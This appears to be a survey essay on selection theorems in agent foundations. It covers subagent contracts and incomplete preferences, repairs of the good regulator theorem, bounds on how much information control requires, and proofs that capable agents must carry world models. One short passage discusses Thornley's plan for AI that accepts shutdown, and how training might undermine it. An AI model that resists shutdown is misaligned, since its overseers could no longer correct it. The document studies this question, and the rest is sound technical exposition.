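The second member would reject the simple contract in the middle row. The coin toss fixes this by keeping the chance of B at 50 percent, so the contract only shifts some probability from A− to A. If the second member instead gave up the veto with 40 percent probability, both members would gain, with expected utilities of 1.65 and 2.1.

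Wentworth and Lorell claim that some contract of this kind exists whenever an agent prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third. They show that if there is no such trio of options, a utility function fits the agent's preferences. They conclude that only utility maximizers are stable, because any other agent has a reason to sign a contract, commit itself or modify itself until it becomes a utility maximizer.

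They presented this as an intuitive argument, hoped somebody else would make it rigorous, and listed several problems with it. The members ignore the future when they trade but not when they sign the contract. If they thought ahead while trading, they might accept a worse pizza in order to swap it later, and the values in the contract would have to change over time. Members with different beliefs about future offers might also fail to agree on the probabilities, although they could then bet with each other.

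### Objections to the contract

Thornley answered in the comments that the contract improves only on a committee that vetoes each trade without looking ahead. An agent that follows his policy for avoiding money pumps and knows that B will lead to A accepts B without needing a contract. If an agent can't see ahead, it misses A but never finds out, so it has no reason to change.

This seems right about an agent that modifies itself. But a selection process doesn't need the agent to notice anything. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or gradient descent might adjust a short-sighted agent's preferences from outside. Thornley accepted that training could have this effect, and that it might be an obstacle to his plan for machines that allow people to shut them down. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains that the plan needs an agent that doesn't mind shifting probability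 between futures in which it is shut down at different times.

Even then, the environment has to reward one choice more often than the other. Thornley imagined a short-sighted agent that must choose between A and B. Half of the time, only choosing B leads to a later chance of an improved A, and the other half, only choosing A leads to a later chance of an improved B. The agent misses its chance half of the time whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or tosses a coin. Completing its preference between A and B gains it nothing, so selection would not favor doing so.

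Other commenters doubted that the members could always reach a deal. One imagined John and David on a desert island, hoping for a boat that can rescue only one of them, and expected a fight. A coin toss would probably suit both of them better, but somebody would have to enforce the result. Economists have a more general reason for doubt. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, and it isn't certain that a trade would benefit both, no voluntary arrangement without outside money can guarantee that every mutually beneficial trade happens.

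An agent may also have incomplete preferences without being made of subagents who could sign a contract. One commenter described a man who expects to love whichever children he has. Before they are born, he would gain by committing to exchange them later for equally good children and a reward. Once they are born, he would refuse the exchange. The argument implies that he should make the commitment, which many people would take as a reason to doubt the argument.

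The main formal follow-up supports the critics. Petersen's theorems show that an agent can keep its preferences incomplete and still avoid dominated strategies if it plans in the way he describes. When a reader raised Wentworth's objection to using decision trees as the main model of an agent's environment, Petersen answered that his results assume nothing about how large or complicated the trees are. But he does assume that the agent plans ahead, so his theorems don't cover the short-sighted agents for which the contract works best.

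### What an economic theorist would recognize

Most of *Why Subagents?* would be familiar to an economic theorist. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, argued that people who stick with what they have may have fixed but incomplete preferences. Their behavior would then be consistent with self-interest, and they would have no reason to change it. In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler describes agents "of several minds" who approve a change only when all their conflicting attitudes favor it. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, used a single model without completeness to explain status quo bias, the tendency to put off choices, and the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often when a clearly worse version of it is also on offer. In psychology, *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses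 incomplete preferences to explain why people favor what they own and stick with projects they have already spent money on.

Theorists had also answered much of the conjecture about uncertainty. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau removed completeness from the version of Savage's theory that Bewley used. The result is a convex set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state. Nau needed a stronger axiom about states to get what Wentworth wanted, a set of members who each have one probability distribution and one utility function. Deriving such a set from the absence of waste in a system with hidden state, as Wentworth conjectured, remains a separate problem, because Nau starts from axioms about preferences at a single time.

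The contract would remind an economist of bargaining theory. Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who deny that markets have a representative agent why they aren't rich, since somebody could charge a fee for arranging the missing contracts. But the denial usually concerns Gorman's condition, which can fail even in an efficient market, where no mutually beneficial trades remain. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, the outcome of a competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, with weights that depend on their initial wealth. An efficient market can therefore have a utility function in Negishi's sense without having a representative agent in Gorman's. In incomplete markets, arranging the missing contracts may produce real gains, but the costs of information and enforcement could easily exceed them.

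Using a random contract to complete an agent's preferences may be new in its details, and a rigorous version with weak assumptions about future offers would probably interest theorists. A proof of Wentworth's conjecture that committee-like behavior rarely evolves without committee-like machinery would probably interest them too. The economists' theorems describe an agent's choices and don't imply that there are actual committee members inside it.

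## Repairs of the good regulator theorem since 2021

Some months before he proposed the selection theorem program, Wentworth tried in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) to prove something about what is inside an agent. He started from Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, whose title and summary he considered perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He made some small corrections to the old theorem, then proved a new one showing that certain regulators must store something equivalent to a model.

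### Acting on data instead of the true state

Conant and Ashby's proof lets the regulator see S, the true state of the system. Wentworth's regulator sees only some data, X, and the outcome depends on S and the regulator's action, R.

The 1970 proof still works if the data always determine the state. Suppose the commuter with the umbrella can either see rain on the window or hear it on the roof. The simplest optimal commuter reacts to both in the same way, as if she first worked out whether it was raining and then acted on that alone.

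When the data leave the state uncertain, Wentworth replaces low entropy with high expected utility as the goal. A regulator that has observed x should choose the action r that maximizes

Σ P(s | x) × u(r, s), summed over the possible states s,

where u(r, s) is the utility of taking action r in state s. The data affect this sum only through the posterior P(s | x). If a gray sky and a falling barometer both mean a 30 percent chance of rain, they pose exactly the same problem, and a commuter who answered them differently would be needlessly complicated. So the action of every simplest optimal regulator is a function of the posterior.

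The theorem still concerns only behavior. A commuter who had memorized a list of skies, each marked "umbrella" or "no umbrella", would satisfy it without estimating a probability.

### A memory that must serve many games

Wentworth's main result, which others have named the Gooder Regulator theorem, divides the regulator's task into stages:

1. The regulator receives data X about the state S.
2. It stores a memory M, which is a function of X, and loses access to the data themselves.
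3. A signal Y arrives and determines which game the regulator is playing, meaning how its action and the state will produce the outcome.
4. The regulator acts on M and Y.

The theorem assumes that the regulator plays every game optimally and that the memory M contains as little information as optimal play allows. It also assumes that if two values of X lead to different posteriors for S, at least one game requires different actions for them. Under these assumptions, two values of X produce the same value of M if and only if they lead to the same posterior.

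To prove one direction, suppose that x and x′ lead to the same posterior. Then in every game, each action has the same expected utility after x as after x′, so the same action is best. The regulator can therefore store both values as one memory without losing expected utility, so the smallest memory combines them.

For the other direction, suppose that x and x′ lead to different posteriors. By the richness assumption, they require different actions in some game. If the regulator stored them as the same memory, it would act the same way after both in that game, and so act wrongly after at least one. An optimal regulator must therefore store them differently.

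For example, suppose the trader reads one of four weather reports in spring and can remember only a code for it. Later, somebody offers her a ticket that pays $1 if there is a drought. She learns the price only then.

| Report | Probability of drought | At $0.50 | At $0.65 | Memory needed for both prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Refuse | Refuse | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | Refuse | Refuse | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | Buy | Refuse | 2 |
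| D | 0.7 | Buy | Buy | 3 |

If the price is always $0.50, she needs only two memory states, one for "refuse" and one for "buy". If it may also be $0.65, she must distinguish C from D and needs three states, one for each posterior. She never needs to distinguish A from B. If the reports are equally likely, the two-state memory holds 1 bit, the three-state memory 1.5 bits, and the full report 2 bits.

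The assumption of optimal play matters here. If the trader confused C with D, she would lose an average of only 1.25 cents each time she was offered a ticket at $0.65. A selection process that was insensitive to such small losses would not favor the third memory state.

The theorem also requires a penalty for using memory. Without one, she could do just as well by remembering the whole report. Her memory would still have to distinguish different posteriors, but it could also contain any amount of other information.

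Wentworth assumed a unique optimal strategy to simplify the proof, and wrote that the conclusion holds without this assumption. That is true if the richness assumption requires a game in which no single action is best after both values of X. If the higher price were $0.60 instead of $0.65, the trader would be indifferent at that price after report C and would want to buy after D. Her sets of best actions would differ, but both would contain "buy", so two memory states would be enough.

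Readers quickly applied the theorem to neural networks. In this application, the training data are X, the network's adjustable parameters are the memory M, and a new input is Y. One reader hoped this would show that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks must build and use internal models of their environments. Wentworth thought the idea was basically right, but that fitting each type of network into the theorem would take careful work. The theorem covers only networks that already perform optimally and store no unnecessary information, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee either condition.

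### What statisticians and control theorists already had

Statisticians would recognize the trader's three-state memory as a minimal sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about S and nothing else. Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé showed how to construct one in 1950, and R. R. Bahadur extended the theory in 1954. Lehmann and Scheffé grouped two possible data sets together if the ratio of their probabilities is the same in every state of the world. By Bayes' rule, this happens exactly when the two lead to the same posterior, provided the prior gives every state some probability. The posterior is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic, a result now so familiar that lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare mention it in a brief aside.

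The forum post *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* makes the same connection. It calls Wentworth's result "obviously just a corollary" of a lemma about minimal summaries. The lemma is, in effect, that the posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic. A reply, evidently by Wentworth, agrees entirely about the 1970 theorem and "at least somewhat" about "my own version".

According to the same post, an agent with one fixed goal, such as the trader who always faces a price of $0.50, can store less than the posterior because it needs only the information relevant to that goal. This is why the theorem doesn't conflict with the success of "model-free" reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how valuable its options are without learning how its environment works.

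The second half of Wentworth's theorem has a precedent in the work of the statistician David Blackwell. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) studied when one source of data is more informative than another. By the definition he used, which he credited to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, the first source is more informative if any risk attainable with the second is also attainable with the first, whatever the decision problem. By Blackwell's theorem, this holds exactly when somebody who had only the first source's results could imitate the second by "garbling" them, which means adding random noise or discarding detail. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* presents the theorem in several equivalent forms.

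The trader can recover everything useful in her report from the three-state memory. If the memory is 1, she can toss a coin to choose between A and B, and the result will be just as informative about drought as the original report. She can't recover the distinction between C and D from a two-state memory. Blackwell's theorem implies that she will do worse with the two-state memory in some decision problem, such as the ticket at $0.65. Wentworth's richness assumption requires the games the regulator faces to include such problems.

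In 2023, the forum user paulom worked out this comparison in *Natural Abstraction*. The post derives Blackwell's theorem and Wentworth's in one framework and extends them to a ranking of all possible memories. One memory is at least as good as another for every goal that depends on S exactly when the second memory's information about S is a garbling of the first's. The post also shows that agents with too little memory need not agree on what to keep. A trader with only two memory states does best to separate A and B from C and D when the price is $0.50, but D from the rest when it is $0.65.

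Paulom also disputes Wentworth's claim that M itself contains the posterior. Memory state 3 is only a label, and would be the same if report D had meant a 90 percent chance of drought. The memory state and the rule for using it together encode the probability. If the trader plays optimally at every possible price, her rule for state 3 is to buy below $0.70 and refuse above it, so an observer who knew both the label and the rule could infer that the probability is 70 percent. If the rule covered only the two prices in the table, the observer could infer only that the probability is above 65 percent.

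In control theory, the closest precedent is the belief state, the posterior over a system's current state given all the measurements so far. Karl Johan Åström and Charlotte Striebel showed in 1965 that a controller with noisy measurements can act optimally if it stores only its belief state. After each action and measurement, it updates the belief state and can discard everything older. Their result covers any number of rounds, while Wentworth's theorem covers only two, but it doesn't show that the controller must store the posterior.

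| Older result | What it shares with Wentworth's theorem | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient statistic | The smallest adequate summary groups data by their posteriors | The summary must keep all information about S, whether or not any decision requires it |
| Blackwell's theorem | A memory that loses information about S does worse in some game | It considers every possible game instead of a given set |
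| Belief state | The posterior is enough for optimal decisions | It covers many rounds, but doesn't show that the posterior is necessary |

The mathematics would therefore be familiar to a statistician. Wentworth contributed the setup, which turns a fact about summaries into a claim about whichever part of an agent carries information from the first stage to the last. One commenter suggested using this to search for models inside real systems, by finding the parts of a system's state that persist until it makes a decision. The theorem doesn't specify what form the memory takes or whether the agent plans with it, so the trader could still use a table with six entries, one for each combination of memory and price.

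A variety of games is also unnecessary if the player has to state a probability. Suppose somebody asks the trader for a number q between 0 and 1 and pays her 1 − (q − S)² dollars, where S is 1 in a drought and 0 otherwise. Her expected payment is highest when q equals her posterior probability of drought, so she again needs three memory states. Animals and machines rarely have to state probabilities, so Wentworth's varied games give a more plausible reason why they might need to remember them.

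### Harwood's version for entropy

When Wentworth replaced entropy with expected utility, he left open whether the simpler result about posteriors also holds for a regulator that minimizes entropy. A regulator that maximizes expected utility can choose its best action separately for each observation, but one that minimizes entropy can't, because entropy depends on the outcomes across all observations. If the commuter is always wet on gray days and always dry on blue ones, the outcome is certain on each kind of day but uncertain over the whole year, so her best action on gray days depends on what she does on blue ones.

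Alfred Harwood settled the question in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* in January 2025. Suppose that after some observation x, a regulator takes action r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture:

D = q × D₁ + (1 − q) × D₂.

Here D₁ is the distribution that would result if the regulator always took r₁ after x, and D₂ the distribution if it always took r₂, with its behavior after other observations unchanged. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of D is at least q times the entropy of D₁ plus (1 − q) times the entropy of D₂, and strictly greater unless D₁ and D₂ are the same. Always taking one of the two actions, for at least one of them, therefore gives entropy no higher than the mixture does, and lower if D₁ and D₂ differ. An optimal regulator randomizes only when doing so doesn't change the distribution of outcomes, and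 the simplest optimal regulator doesn't randomize at all.

If two observations give the same posterior and the regulator takes r₁ after one and r₂ after the other, the outcomes have the same distribution as if it had made a single observation and randomized between the two actions. So it can use one action for both observations without raising the entropy. It follows that the simplest entropy-minimizing regulator chooses its action as a function of the posterior, which is Harwood's theorem. The proof also works when chance affects the outcome directly, and it doesn't need Conant and Ashby's assumption that only one distribution of outcomes has the lowest entropy.

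Harwood calls the theorem "behavioural", not "structural". It fills a gap that Wentworth left, but the proof uses only the concavity of entropy, so information theorists would probably regard it as an exercise.

In the comments, a critic asked for a practical example and objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modeling or learning anything. Harwood answered that the theorem describes a toy model and is probably "pretty useless for most practical applications of control theory", but defended the interest in entropy. A thermostat could achieve an average of 25°C by letting the temperature range evenly from −25°C to 75°C, but a better one would keep it in a much narrower band. The critic remained unconvinced by Harwood's argument that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though never sufficient.

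### Testing the internal model principle

Harwood, Alex Altair and Jose Faustino, who worked together in the Dovetail fellowship, also examined whether the internal model principle could serve as a selection theorem. They wanted a theorem showing that successful agents must contain a world model and a search process. The principle sounds promising because it requires a controller to contain a model of the disturbances.

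In Faustino's example, an agent chases a target around a ring of squares. The target moves one square to the right at each step. The agent stands still until the target reaches it and then moves along with it. From then on, the agent's position is an internal model of the target's, in the sense of the principle. Faustino found it very hard to construct less trivial examples that met all the conditions, and asked readers to send some.

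In May 2025, Harwood published a list of seven gaps between the principle and the theorem they wanted. Several concern the assumption that the controller ignores the outside world as long as the system is on target. Real controllers make small corrections all the time, and an agent in a partly random world has to. The principle also doesn't explain how the system reached its target or what would happen if something pushed it away. Its conclusion covers only the good states, but an agent that wants to improve the world needs a model of the bad ones too.

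Harwood also wanted the model to respond to changes in the world. Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, always show the same time, so each counts as a model of the other. But if somebody breaks the clock in Brighton, the one in Aberystwyth keeps going. The principle also doesn't require the controller to do anything, a gap the example illustrates because neither clock influences the other. Finally, Harwood endorsed Thobani's objection that even a rock can meet the conditions.

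Harwood concluded that these conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for behaving like an agent. This would matter little to control engineers, who use the principle to design controllers, not to recognize agents. The list is more useful as a specification for a future theorem. Harwood observed that regulators in the good regulator theorems respond to a random environment but don't model how it changes, while controllers in the internal model principle do the reverse, and suggested combining the two. A controller with a belief state already does both, because it predicts how the state will change and corrects the prediction with each measurement. However, a proof that a successful agent must have something like a belief state is still missing.

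### How much information control requires

The good regulator theorems apply only to regulators that perform as well as possible. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a theorem in 2000, and developed it in 2004, that covers imperfect regulators. Alignment researchers discussed it in two forum posts, the first in December 2025.

A system starts in a random state X, a controller takes an action A, and the system ends up in state Y. The controller's success is the reduction in entropy, H(X) − H(Y). A "blind" controller chooses its action without any information about X. It may still reduce entropy, as earplugs reduce noise without detecting it. Noise-canceling headphones do better because they pick up the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave. The theorem limits how much better a controller can do:

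H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A).

B is the largest reduction that a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution. I(X; A) is the mutual information between the state and the action, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state.

The proof is short. Consider only the cases in which the controller takes one particular action a. Within these cases the action is fixed, so the controller might as well be blind, and it reduces entropy by at most B. Averaging over all actions gives

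H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ B.

Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(Y) is at least H(Y | A), which is at least H(X | A) − B. The reduction H(X) − H(Y) is therefore at most H(X) − H(X | A) + B. The difference H(X) − H(X | A) is the mutual information between X and A, which completes the proof.

In one example, a computer secretly picks a string of five binary digits at random, and a player enters a string of her own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible, and she may see some of the digits before she chooses.

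| Digits she sees | Lowest entropy of the output, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 |

The first few digits help her very little because she still has to guess the rest. The theorem allows much larger gains. B is 1 bit here because, if the computer picked only between 11111 and 00000, a blind player who always entered 11111 could remove all the uncertainty. When she knows four digits, the theorem therefore permits a reduction of 5 bits, while the best player achieves 2.17.

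*Proof Explained*, the second of the two posts, presents the inequality as a selection theorem. If a process selects a controller that reduces entropy by more than B, the number of bits of information the controller's actions share with the environment must be at least the excess over B. The result holds at every level of performance, so it is better suited to evolution or machine learning than a theorem about perfect regulators.

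But mutual information is a very weak kind of model. A player who sees the whole string and always enters its opposite has all five bits of mutual information and achieves nothing. The theorem also covers only a single step, and as in Conant and Ashby's theorem, any predictable outcome counts as success, whether good or bad.

Ashby had come close to this result in 1956. In his table of disturbances and replies, no outcome appears twice in a column, so a regulator that always gives the same reply removes no uncertainty and B is zero. In that case, the inequality becomes

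entropy of the outcome ≥ entropy of the disturbance − mutual information between disturbance and reply.

Ashby's law of requisite variety uses the entropy of the regulator's replies instead of the mutual information. This makes it a weaker statement, because random replies would have high entropy but no mutual information. Touchette and Lloyd's version accounts for random replies and for passive protection, such as the tortoise's shell.

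Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, relates control to information without assuming any probabilities for the system's states. The world and the regulator are deterministic computer programs that together produce a string of output. The complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Ruffini measures regulation by the gap Δ, the complexity of the output with the regulator off minus its complexity with the regulator on. The regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest description of the world's program, and M is the number of bits saved.

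Ruffini then gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, halving it for each extra bit, and proves that after one has seen the output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

C × 2^M × 2^(−Δ),

where C is a constant. From this, Ruffini infers that a regulator with much less information about the world than Δ is exponentially unlikely. The inference doesn't follow, because the bound applies to each pair separately and there can be exponentially many pairs. Consider a radio with a mute button. With the button pressed, the output is silence, which has a very short description. Without it, the output could be any of roughly 2^Δ different noises. Each particular radio is extremely improbable, but all of them together are not, and the mute button contains almost no information about any of them.

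### Beliefs attributed by an observer

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, by Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci, proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. In this version of the theorem, the model depends on the observer's interpretation as well as on the regulator.

Their agent has an internal state that determines its action. The environment's state changes in response to the action and produces a sensor reading, which changes the agent's internal state. All these changes follow fixed rules. An observer specifies a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state, such as those in which a room is comfortable or an animal's body temperature is healthy. The agent is a good regulator if there is a "regulating set", a nonempty collection of good combinations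 that the whole system never leaves once inside.

A simple thermostat illustrates the theorem. When its heater is on, the temperature rises by one degree per step, and when the heater is off, it falls by one degree. The thermostat switches the heater off when it senses 21 degrees or more and on when it senses 19 or less. At 20 degrees, it leaves the heater as it is. The good temperatures are 19, 20 and 21. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on, the system repeats the same four steps forever:

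| Heater | Temperature | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | Warms to 20; the heater stays on |
| On | 20 | Warms to 21; the heater switches off |
| Off | 21 | Cools to 20; the heater stays off |
| Off | 20 | Cools to 19; the heater switches on |

These four combinations form a regulating set. The observer takes the thermostat's "belief" in each state to be the set of temperatures that occur with that state, which is 19 or 20 when the heater is on and 20 or 21 when it is off. These sets don't include probabilities.

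The beliefs also change in a logical way. Someone who thought the temperature was 19 or 20 would expect it to be 20 or 21 after a step of heating, and would conclude that it was 21 if the sensor then registered 21. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief is "20 or 21", which is correct but less precise. The definition allows an agent to forget details in this way, as long as it never rules out something that is still possible.

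The general proof likewise takes the agent's beliefs in a given internal state to be all the environment states that accompany it in the regulating set. The system can never leave the regulating set exactly when whatever happens next is always among the possibilities that the agent's new beliefs allow. Because the regulating set contains only good combinations, the agent also always believes that its goal is being met. Virgo and colleagues prove that being a good regulator is equivalent to having such beliefs, and acknowledge that the beliefs and goals are the regulating set and the good set "in disguise".

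The theorem is general in that it requires neither Conant and Ashby's restriction to the simplest regulators nor the internal model principle's assumption that the controller receives no signal while on target. Unlike the Bayesian reasoner that Baltieri and colleagues derived from that principle, this agent can change its beliefs because of what it observes. But what the theorem shows is limited, because the observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the goal is, and which regulating set to use, and different choices lead to different beliefs. Still, the observer can make these interpretations only if the regulator succeeds. Virgo and colleagues expect that extending the theorem to random environments won't be straightforward.

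They presented the theorem at a 2025 conference on artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce lifelike behavior in machines and simulations. Researchers in the field know of many apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's slogan. In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described simple vehicles that seek out or avoid light because their sensors are wired to their motors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep looking at it instead of storing a description.

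Virgo and colleagues answer that such agents do have models, but that these may be trivial. Their extreme case is a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its beliefs never change, however complicated the room around it. Under the theorem, an observer can say that the doorstop believes the door is in one of its acceptable positions, though there is little reason to do so. The opposite extreme is a detective who searches for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect remains. The detective's internal state changes with each discovery, so the beliefs attributed to the detective under the theorem should reflect real knowledge of the case.

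Many artificial-life agents fall between the two. A light-seeking vehicle that retains only its latest sensor reading can have beliefs that change with that reading, but it can't remember a lamp it passed a minute ago. Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. But they reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that anyone who designs a regulator must begin by building a model, since a doorstop works without one.

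## Proofs since 2024 that capable agents must carry a world model

Since 2024, machine-learning researchers have proved that if an agent performs well enough across many changes to its surroundings, or many different goals, an observer could reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices. An agent with only one job may not need such a model. The main theorems define "world model" in different ways, but they also cover agents that make mistakes, which most versions of the good regulator theorem don't.

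### Adapting to a changed environment

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines a world model as a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its causes. Such a model can be used to predict what will happen if somebody intervenes, for example by irrigating a field, which a record of correlations can't do. In the paper, an agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment. Before the agent decides, somebody changes the environment and tells the agent about the change, without letting it practice.

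The proof covers changes that alter a variable without regard to the others, such as forcing it to a fixed value, and random mixtures of such changes. If the agent decides optimally after each one, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility.

The proof extracts the model by adjusting the mixture until the agent's decision flips. Suppose the trader can pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the wheat crop fails. She buys it whenever failure is more likely than not. An observer who knows the price, but nothing about farming, tries three kinds of change:

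| Change to the environment | What else happens, with probability q | Her decision flips when q is | Implied chance of crop failure without the extra event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blight destroys the crop | 27.5% | 31% |
| A drought is certain | Somebody saves the crop | 37.5% | 80% |
| Irrigation prevents drought | Blight destroys the crop | 44.4% | 10% |

In the first row, for example, the chance of failure is q + (1 − q) × f, where f is the ordinary chance. Setting this equal to 0.5 at q = 0.275 gives f = 0.31. The other two rows show that drought causes crop failure and doesn't merely accompany it. If d is the probability of a drought, then 0.31 = 0.8 × d + 0.1 × (1 − d), which gives d = 0.3. The observer has learned how likely a drought is and how it affects the crop, although the trader has never bet on the weather.

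The theorem holds for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average, and so doesn't affect the agent's decisions. If the agent has some regret, the observer recovers an approximate model, which may lack the weaker causal links. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can make low-regret decisions after such changes.

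So if the training data show only that drought and crop failure go together, and not which causes which, no learning method can produce an agent that copes with all of these changes. But the theorem makes a strong assumption, that the agent copes with changes to every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with a narrower range of changes would reveal part of the causal model.

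### Either-or goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state and reach any state from any other. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and an estimate of these transition probabilities counts as a world model. A goal is a series of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

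Suppose a robot has a 30 percent chance of opening a stiff door each time it tries. An observer who doesn't know this gives it an either-or goal:

- press the green button, then open the door at most k times in ten tries; or
- press the red button, then open the door more than k times in ten tries.

The first button press shows which half of the goal the robot is pursuing. If k is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38 percent, so the best robot presses red. If k is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65 percent, so it presses green. The robot switches at k = 3, so the estimate is 3 out of 10, or 0.3. The estimate is rough because any probability between about 26 and 35 percent would produce the same switch. More tries give a finer estimate.

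A less capable robot may switch at the wrong value of k, but not by much. If its failure rate is 40 percent, its chance of success must be at least 60 percent of the best available chance. It might already press green when k is 2, because green then has a 38 percent chance of success and the best available chance is 62 percent. It can't press green when k is 1, because green then has only a 15 percent chance and the best available is 85 percent.

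The general bound, for a transition with probability p and goals of depth n, is

|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with N tries has a depth of 2N + 1, because each try takes two steps and the button press takes one. For the stiff door, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Failure rate | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| 90 percent | 0.145 | 0.014 |

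Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must reveal an accurate model if the goals are long enough. The model may still be wrong about rare events, since an error of 0.005 is five times the probability of something that happens one time in a thousand. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small set of simple goals, about n for each transition.

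This world model contains less than the causal model that Richens and Everitt recover. Suppose a drought and a crop failure happen in the same time step. An agent that knows how often they occur together can pursue any goal in that environment, but it may not know whether preventing the drought would save the crop. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

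They also tested a simplified procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents at each level of training. For the least trained agents, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 on goals of depth 10, and deeper goals lowered it only to 0.155. For the best trained agents, it was 0.031 on goals of depth 200 or more. At every level of training and every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

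But these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a model that is known to be there, using only the agent's choices. The remaining error is about as large as one would expect in the agents' own estimates, since 10,000 steps allow only about 100 trials of each action in each state. The experiment doesn't address the more interesting question of whether the procedure would also find a model in an agent built without one.

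### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

An agent needs no world model if all its goals must be achieved immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, one cannot infer limits on any transition probability from its choices.

When a goal takes only one step, an agent's choices show only how it ranks the actions. A robot may choose the left lever because it is more likely than the right one to open the door, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.002 and 0.001. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any transition probability from 0 to 1. Longer goals reveal more because the agent has to compare the probability of one series of events with that of another.

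### True probabilities and believed ones

The probabilities in Savage's theorem are the agent's own beliefs and may be wrong. A trader who is certain of a drought that never comes can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Richens and colleagues add that it may be possible to fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, which doesn't need to have learned anything.

Their own theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in that environment. It requires no axioms about preferences. It also avoids the ambiguity between beliefs and utilities that Baccelli found in Savage's result, because the observer sets the goal and the theorem assumes that the agent pursues it.

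One can instead assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure then recovers the agent's beliefs. This version requires only the agent's favorite action, whereas Savage's theorem requires a complete ranking. But it can't show that the agent has a model, because it assumes one.

### Bets and average regret

Limiting the failure rate on every goal is a demanding condition, as the experiment showed. Nayebi requires only low average regret over a set of test goals, and allows the agent to choose at random. The test goals are nearly the same either-or goals as before, but Nayebi treats them as bets.

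Regret here is the shortfall in the chance of success, as a share of the best possible chance. Suppose one side of a bet wins 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w has a regret of w × (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.67w. In general, if the better side wins with probability 0.5 + m, where m is called the margin,

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

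If an agent's average regret is 0.02 on bets with a margin of at least 0.25, it picks the worse side at most 3 percent of the time. Bets with very small margins reveal little, because an agent can get them wrong with almost no increase in its regret. But in a long series of tries, only a small share of the values of k lead to such bets.

To estimate a transition probability, the observer adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than k" over all values of k, subtracts a half, and divides by the number of tries, n. The average error over all transitions is at most

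t/√n + (average regret)/c + a term of order 1/n,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The margin γ is whatever value the observer uses to separate informative bets from uninformative ones. If γ is 0.25, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. For an average regret of 0.02, and ignoring the last term, the bound is

- 0.173 + 0.03, or about 0.20, with 100 tries;
- 0.017 + 0.03, or about 0.05, with 10,000 tries.

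By the steps of Nayebi's proof, the ignored term is at most about 0.035 in the first case and negligible in the second.

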